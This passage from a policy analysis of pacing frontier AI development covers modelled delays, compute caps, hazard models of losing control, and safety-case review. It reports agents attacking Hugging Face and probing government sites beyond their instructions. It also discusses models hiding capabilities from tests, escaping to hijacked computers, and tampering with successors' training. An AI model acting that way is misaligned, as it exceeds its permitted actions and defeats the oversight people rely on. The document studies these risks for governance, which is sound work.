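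The two disagree much more about waiting periods. In the 2025 forecast, banning new models from research would not slow progress, because labour does not limit it. In Gan's scenario, the ban could be one of the strongest limits. METR's tentative finding that help from AI drove most of Anthropic's recent acceleration supports Gan. Whitfill and colleagues themselves say their model holds only until AI labour starts to drive progress in this way.

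Their forecast still gives a sense of how much chip supply could matter. It uses OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project used its own simulation of AI progress to test several limits. Lifland reports results for waiting periods and for a postponed training run, and Larsen and Dean give a rough estimate for a compute cap. In the table, "full automation of AI research" means that an AI matches the top human researchers in that field. The "rapid phase" is the period in which AI-driven research accelerates itself, often called an intelligence explosion.

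| Limit | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
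| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The rapid phase | About a year |

The waiting periods delay the later milestone by more than their own length because they apply to each successive model. If a new model starts helping researchers two weeks late, its successor is finished later and then has to wait another two weeks.

The postponement lasts three times as long as the 14-day wait but achieves much less, because research continues in the meantime. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods make a given amount of training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 16% more out of the same compute. If compute doubles every six months, the company also has about 17% more of it by then. Together, these gains make the run about a third more powerful than it would have been on the original date. The company mainly loses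 the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, and warns elsewhere that unused methods can build up and cause a burst of progress once training resumes.

All of these numbers are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions and rest on some generous assumptions. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the rapid phase. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

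*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the simulation's forecast for full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than in the group's previous model. One major reason was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. That revision is far larger than any delay in the table. The delays may be more reliable than the dates, since a wrong starting date affects the forecasts with and without a limit equally. But an error about how much AI helps researchers would directly affect the estimates for waiting periods.

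Lifland and colleagues' policy views also give them some motive to describe Anthropic's measures as too small. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. They welcome waiting periods but want longer ones, and Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

Gan's equation can be used to partly check the estimated delay from the compute cap. If a company that normally spends 64% of its compute on capability research must cut that share to 15%, the 18 months become about 27. This 9-month delay is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Gan took much of the scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

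### Delays that companies have accepted

So far companies have chosen their own delays, mostly after something went wrong. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical in its safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, and that a White House official said the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

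OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms that the company slowed development because of the attack on Hugging Face and the findings about Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that did not yet meet new security requirements. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after it learned that its agents had carried out the attack.

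Some of the safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. Even if all capability research needed this much extra compute, it would slow by less than 10% under Gan's square root.

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that these were good first steps, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's record supports his view. In February 2026, according to Axios, the company withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

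OpenAI paused training again in September, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses. A few days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a release does not by itself stop the company from using the model for research, so it may do little to slow development of the next one.

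On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. This was the most recent delay, and it did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Lifland describes this wait as an experiment.

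Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in the race to release the next model. Lifland's estimate of 2–3 days is consistent with this, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks and the world gets only a little more time before dangerous capabilities arrive. The 14-day wait attracted less attention but would probably delay those capabilities more, if Anthropic keeps to it for successive models.

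### When a model is more capable than believed

A compute cap does not depend on estimates of a model's capability. An auditor counts chips and hours, so the cap still applies if a model hides its abilities in a test. But the cap limits only the compute term, *xK*, in Gan's equation. If the regulator underestimates the model, research productivity, φ, is higher than assumed. A tenfold cut in compute still makes research 3.2 times slower than it would be without the cap, but if the model makes research 3.2 times as productive as expected, research under the cap moves as fast as the regulator had expected it to move with no cap.

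Amodei's waiting period is more vulnerable to this mistake because it never starts for a model whose abilities the tests understate. A rule based on age avoids this problem because a model's age doesn't depend on its test scores. But if a model keeps its original date when developers refine it, it could become much more capable and still count as nine months old. The rule would have to restart the clock after every significant refinement, and someone would have to decide which refinements were significant.

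A full pause could increase the use of the models a company already has. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45% of a company's compute, so if they got all of it during a pause, the compute running existing models would more than double. If one of those models were more dangerous than anyone believed, more than twice as many copies of it could be running.

An underestimated model could also weaken the auditing on which these limits depend. Larsen and Dean propose using AI classifiers to help sort the jobs in a company's logs, and in many companies AI agents already start some of those jobs. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a compute log would probably have recorded much of the agents' activity as ordinary testing, because that is what they were supposed to be doing. Auditors could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of jobs by hand and by using classifiers that the company's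 newest models cannot alter. But they would still see only the company's own chips, so if a model escaped and ran on hijacked computers elsewhere, as Amodei fears, its work would not count towards the company's compute cap.

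## What the extra time does to the risk of losing control

Slowing AI development lowers the risk of losing control only if people use the extra time to make AI systems safer. Meanwhile, companies keep running the models they already have, some of which may be able to get past their restrictions. A delay can therefore reduce the risk or add to it, depending on how dangerous the existing models are and how quickly safety research produces results.

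### Danger from time and danger from progress

Economists describe this kind of risk with a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's work, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Gan distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard builds up the longer people operate a model of a given capability, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable model, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. It depends on how much capability rises, regardless of speed.

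To turn hazard into a probability, add it up over the whole period and call the total *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is then

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where e^(−*H*) is the chance of getting through the period without one. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The result is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe in March leaves no chance of a first one in April.

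Suppose a company needs 18 months to get from its present models to much more capable ones. Running its models carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the whole advance carries a step hazard of 0.5. The total hazard is 18 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.68, which gives the company a 49% chance of losing control. If a regulator makes the company take twice as long but nobody does any more safety research, the state hazard doubles to 0.36, the step hazard stays at 0.5, and the risk rises to 58%. If the company uses the extra time for research that halves both hazards, the total hazard falls to 0.43 and the risk to 35%.

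In this example, safety research has to cut both hazards by about 21% before the delay lowers the risk. Underestimating the danger of the models already running makes a delay look better than it is. If they are three times as dangerous as everyone believes, the state hazard is 0.03 a month. The risk is then 65% without the delay and 79% with it, and the research has to cut both hazards by about 34% for the delay to stop adding risk.

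### Safety knowledge, a ceiling and a deadline

The example treats every month as equally dangerous, but a more capable model is probably more dangerous to run. Gan allows for this by letting both hazards depend on *F*, the capability of the company's best model. The hazard in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Safety research adds to the stock. In the basic version nothing reduces it, so whatever researchers learn from today's models also protects people against later ones. Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves every hazard from then on.

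Extra compute speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something by watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. A company that raises this share from 5% to 100% therefore learns only 2.74 times as fast.

In Gan's scenario, the 18 months at full speed carry a 75% risk of losing control. The hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of a catastrophe in that month would be about 70%.

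The regulator in this scenario promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, a limit used as a proxy for the time a rival would need to catch up. Development may therefore take at most 30 months.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety knowledge the last and most capable model requires:

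1. Without any safety knowledge, that model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. With all the company's compute on safety research, each halving takes just over 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. This fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

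Below that level, the company cannot keep both promises, however it schedules pauses and restarts. A workable plan needs somewhat more, because the company also needs compute to develop the models.

Under Gan's plan, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, and capability does not advance. Capability research then resumes with an eighth of the company's compute, which by that time is enough to follow the full-speed path exactly 12 months late. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

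Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The risk of losing control is 8% at that level and 2% at the assumed productivity. The 75% risk for a company going at full speed is also for the assumed productivity, so that risk would be higher at 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed productivity, Gan can neither offer a plan nor rule one out.

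Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received. The percentage is fairly small because the company then returns to normal service with far more compute than it had at the start. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% over five years, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

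At the assumed productivity, the plan would also keep the hazard below the ceiling if every hazard were about eight times as high as the assessors believed. At a productivity of 0.69, it has no room for underestimated hazards, because the hazard just reaches the ceiling at the end.

The ceiling alone does not guarantee that slowing down reduces the risk of losing control. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's risk is far lower because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the time. Gan points out that a limit on the total hazard would restrict the overall risk directly.

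### Which inputs are judgments

All of these results rest on judgments and assumptions rather than estimates from data. The AI Futures Project supplied the main judgments: the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year that a rival would need. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan added other assumptions, such as that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed.

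The productivity of safety research matters most, but nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's 40% risk estimate, treating the regime behind that estimate as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level and no growth in compute. For such a pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. If the 40% is too low, the 8.3% is too high and the 17.2 months are too short.

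Other people put the risk at full speed much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would find it easier to meet.

The plan also relies on safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it is no longer useful by the time the most capable models arrive, learning first works only if research is at least about 1.07 times as productive as assumed. A loss of that size is a serious possibility. If Amodei was right that researchers could learn little about later models from those of 2023, lessons from the models at the start of Gan's 18 months may also carry over poorly.

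Waiting until models are more capable can then be better. If half of the knowledge loses its value and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. The later pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one, so starting too early adds little risk in this scenario.

### When a delay adds risk

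A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but people still face the state hazard of the model they are running. Suppose that *A* is the total hazard still to come without a pause, *w* is the monthly hazard of the model in use, and *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain each month. After a pause of *T* months, followed by the same development path as before, the hazard to come is

(*w*/*m*)(1 − e^(−*mT*)) + *A*e^(−*mT*).

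The left-hand term is the danger of waiting, and the right-hand term is the danger that remains afterwards. In a short pause, each month of waiting removes about *mA* − *w* of hazard. At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.0024, so a month of waiting removes about 0.117 and is clearly worthwhile. By month 15.9, another month of waiting at the usual level of safety research adds risk, because the model in use has become more dangerous and little hazard lies ahead. If all compute goes to customers during the pause, this happens by month 14.8.

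In Gan's scenario, a company that waits for a serious incident before pausing, as most have so far, could easily act too late, unless it also makes the running model safer or takes it out of service.

Gan compares several rules at different levels of research productivity. The table shows how many percentage points each rule changes the risk of losing control, which is 75% at full speed. Every rule except the last delays some milestone by about a year.

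| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | No effect at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares, leaving 7.7% for capability research | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |
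| Capability research only with models 21 months old | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

The rule about older models does badly when safety research is weak, because it slows development most at the end, when each extra month of running the models is most dangerous. The risk ceiling has a similar effect, since it slows development only once the hazard is high. Both rules do much better if safety research becomes more productive as compute grows. The rule about older models then lowers the risk by 36 points, and the risk ceiling lowers it by 74.

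The results for the ceiling also depend on what Gan holds constant. In the table, Gan keeps the risk at full speed at 75% however weak the research is. If Gan instead keeps the hazards fixed and halves the productivity, the risk at full speed is 93.5%. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1%, but development finishes almost three years late.

An early pause lowers the risk even when safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason alone, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

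This reason to pause is fragile because it depends on Gan's assumption that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If rushing raises the hazard by more than that, for instance because testers cannot keep up, catching up after a pause could add risk. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht objects to pauses on similar grounds. Leicht thinks that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers a rule that lets the pace rise and fall with society's ability to cope.

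### Safety research without a delay

The last row of the table covers safety research without delay. Customers give up some compute to safety researchers, and every new model still arrives on its original date. In Gan's equations, this cannot add risk even if the research is useless, because nobody spends longer at any dangerous level.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) looks more closely at who should give up the compute and when. Gan assumes that the company starts with 5% of its compute in safety research, and notes that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. The regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

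If customers give up the same share of compute throughout, safety research rises to 14.8% and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. Spending more of that compute early lowers the risk to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Customers lose less by giving up compute early because the first models are less useful to them. Early compute also helps safety most because what researchers learn from it protects people during nearly all of the dangerous period. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

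If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, it therefore removes about a third of the risk without any slowdown. Also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more point at this level of sacrifice.

Delay becomes more useful when the regulator wants a much lower risk and little compute is left to take from customers. If the regulator lets customers lose 69% of their services over the 18 months, the best plan without a delay leaves a 30% risk. Adding a delay of up to about five months in capability research reduces the risk to about 21% or 15%, depending on how much of the compute freed at the end customers can use. But this again depends on productive research. If research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, taking compute from customers removes more hazard than taking the same amount from capability research, because slower development leaves people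 exposed to each model for longer.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A regulator will learn more about AI as development goes on, so a limit that seems right today may be wrong next year. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study what kind of rule works best in that situation. They consider a technology that is either good or bad for society, but no one knows which. People learn by doing, when they scale the technology up and see what happens, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays any benefits.

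A company chooses how fast to scale up a technology. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is willing to take more risk than society would like, because it captures a large part of the gains or avoids some of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator uses everything it knows by then to work out how far it would scale the technology if it ran the company. The company may choose any level up to that limit.

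They prove that no other rule in their framework, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result than the limit. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the limit works at least as well as the regulator steering the technology itself, which is the best the regulator could do. If the company chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a reason, such as bad news that the regulator has not heard. Since the company likes risk more than society does, a step that looks too risky to the company is also too risky for society.

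When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit also stands alone among the rules with this guarantee in never giving a regulator reason to abandon it later. This is a practical advantage because a company that expects a regulator to abandon a rule may plan for that.

The results still hold when waiting gives people time to make a bad technology good, even if this becomes harder at a larger scale. Safety research plays a similar role in Gan. Koh and Sanguanmoo show what form a limit should take, but not where it should be, who should decide it or how anyone would enforce it. Gan instead works out how strict a limit can be before it conflicts with a deadline.

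The adaptive limit protects society when a company knows more than its regulator, but not when both are wrong about what the system can do, because the regulator sets the limit using its own beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that a company can hold its technology at the level it chooses. An AI system that escaped its restrictions and spread to other computers would break that assumption, since its scale would increase without any decision by the company. In their June 2026 paper, they wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

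### How much time is enough

Amodei's "extra year or two" is the shortest of the main proposals. In his November essay, he argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll. In Gan's equations, the hazard similarly depends on what researchers have learned.

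The AI Futures Project agrees that choices matter but thinks a year or two is far too short. According to Lifland, making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Even if AI speeds up safety research, the group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown the group wants, so it thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If negotiations during a pause failed, it would favor resuming development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

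Larsen and Dean would use the year gained from their compute cap to set up a more durable system of control. That year could therefore be useful even if safety research made little progress, provided that governments used it to reach an agreement that added many more years.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, wants companies to stop. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He took Dario Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he revised that speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

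Häggström's main complaint is about Anthropic's 14-day wait. If there are six more generations of models before AI can take control, and nothing progresses during the waits, the waits add 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions generous. In Lifland's simulation the delay was only about two to four weeks, which supports Häggström's view that some progress would continue during the waits.

Amodei still opposes a complete stop, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. His argument is strongest if stopping one company would delay the catastrophe, which depends on how its rivals respond.

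The canyon in Häggström's comparison is a step hazard. Driving more slowly helps only if it lets the driver see the edge in time to brake. Amodei is betting that evaluators and safety researchers will be able to detect the danger in time. Häggström has good reason to doubt this, since tests often understate what a model can do. But a company that stops developing new models still faces the state hazard of the ones it runs. Stopping is therefore most attractive if today's models are fairly safe to operate and the next ones are not.

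The disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is largely about how productive safety research is. Gan's formula gives the length of pause a company would need to lower the risk from 75% to 5% if it paused at the start of the 18 months and put all its compute into safety research. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause has to last about 15 months, which fits Amodei's year or two. At half that productivity, it has to last 32 months, and at a quarter, almost seven years, which is closer to what the AI Futures Project has in mind.

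If safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is at least 9.5% however long the company pauses, because the hazard from the model it keeps running accumulates. The same minimum applies if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes but the running model is ten times as dangerous as people believe. To get below it, the company would have to restrict what that model can do or switch it off.

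## Permission that depends on tests and risk assessments

Compute caps and bans on recent models treat safe and dangerous models alike. Regulators can instead judge each case, and let a company train or use a model only after it has shown that the risk is low enough. This approach slows development only where people find danger. It also depends more than any other part of strict control on people judging a model correctly.

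### How a company gets permission

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as records of how its staff use it.
2. The company writes a safety case, a structured argument, open to review, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.
3. Outsiders check the evidence and the reasoning.
4. The company, or a regulator with power to overrule it, decides whether training or use may go ahead. If the argument fails, work stops until the company has dealt with the problem.

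Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of the second step, although Anthropic did not need anyone's approval for it. Its part on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic defends eight claims there. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat Anthropic's evaluations and oversight. Several of the other claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment is unlikely because it has seen no signs of it, which is reassuring only if a model could not have hidden them.

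Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low". A regulator would need a firmer standard, and the AI Futures Project suggested one in the summer of 2026. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a given future period, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a threshold, for example 1% a month. If three companies each posed a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%.

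The group admits that this limit is enormously high. The US aviation regulator accepts at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse. Even so, the group thinks the 1% limit might be very hard to meet while capabilities are changing quickly.

### Release and internal use

A company can seek permission to release a model to the public or to use it internally. Assessors have usually focused on release, when customers first get access. But a company normally has its best model for some time before customers do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that covered only releases would not have stopped them.

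Internal use also gives a model access that no customer could offer. It may write the code that trains its successor, prepare the training data or carry out the company's safety research. A misaligned model could tamper with any of these, and people might then trust the next model because of results that the first one had altered. Six of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers involve its own research, code, training data or computers. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use.

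For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried assessing companies instead of individual model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessing each model on its release.

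### What existing rules and proposals require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Each company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on compute. The law does not require companies to get approval before training or using a model.

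The European Commission's Code of Practice comes closer to a system of permission. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or using a model, or to put it on the market, only if they find the risks acceptable. They also promise to report to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test the model. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must leave a safety margin for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for later improvements. Under the AI Act, the Commission can make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This power is of little use against a model that the company keeps for its own research.

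President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

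Amodei's outline for a federal law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The first three would provide ways to judge a model, and the last two would slow companies down in other ways. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

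Anthropic had earlier shared a less demanding draft bill with Congress. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living, objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Calvin also complained that a compliance framework Anthropic had adopted contained nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility.

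SB 53, the Code and the accord all leave the decision about internal use to the company. Outsiders may learn of the decision and criticise it, but they cannot overrule it.

### Why tie permission to risk

The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regulation was a limit on risk, enforced through outside assessors. The speed of AI development is only a rough guide to its danger. A fixed compute cap causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit should slow companies most when models are dangerous. Models at that stage would also be more useful for safety research, so researchers could achieve more with each extra month.

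A threshold also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, because lowering their estimated risk may let them move on sooner. A compute cap gives them no such reason when the safer design uses more compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that rivals might even agree to use methods ten times less efficient than the best available, if those methods were safer.

The threshold can also lead to a more precise response than a slowdown. Suppose staff catch a model trying to train its successor to serve the model's own aims. Slowing the company by half would leave that model in use. But if assessors judged the company's risk too high, the company would have a reason to withdraw the model until staff had a remedy.

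The think tank IFP proposes a related if-then rule. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company reached that level, regulators would encourage it to move staff and compute towards safety research or useful applications. Like the nine-month wait, this rule might be acceptable to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate dangerously. IFP notes that AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

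The delay therefore depends almost entirely on what the assessors find. It could be zero, or it could be indefinite if no company can bring its risk below the threshold.

### Whether the brakes come too late

Westover (2026) argues against relying on this approach for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay the AI Futures Project published on 30 November 2026. In the version Westover considers, a company needs a convincing safety case to deploy a model and must halt development if auditors reject the safety case. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

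Westover separates this problem from the problem of poor tests by imagining a magic box that always correctly indicates whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Slowing down only when the box gave a warning would still be a mistake. Thieves might steal the methods for building a dangerous model before the company had deployed one. Rivals might not believe a promise to stop later, while slowing down now would show that the company is serious. A company could also avoid trouble by keeping its models private or skipping tests in which they might misbehave, which would leave the public knowing less about what the models can do.

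These are good objections to a rule that covers only deployment. The AI Futures Project's own proposal avoids some of them because its assessors would judge the company's entire operation over a coming period. They could raise their risk estimate if security was weak or the next training run might produce something the company could not handle. The group admitted, though, that the effects of theft by competitors would be hard to include.

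Assessors also have to forecast future risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce far more capable systems. Assessors could allow for this uncertainty by stopping companies early, but they would then be acting on a possible danger instead of a demonstrated one.

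Westover also has two smaller worries. The first is that safety cases will be complicated, so officials could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. The AI Futures Project had already raised this problem, and a compute cap that applies equally to everyone is less open to favouritism. The second is that the procedure might delay companies for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first, but this applies just as much to the measures Westover prefers.

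Those measures include barring models less than six months old, or all models made after January 2026, from AI research, and limiting the compute that companies spend on that research. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment and governments would seek an international ban. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the group's earlier proposal also put simple limits first and left risk thresholds until regulators had time to prepare. Westover thinks regulators are not close to ready.

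### What METR's reviews rest on

Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The best available evidence, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, mostly supports this claim.

When METR reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It thought the model might be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

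In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

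The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more worrying. It considered Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested.

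Jurkovic and colleagues based this lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted parts of it but did neither, which makes the review's criticism of the company easier to believe.

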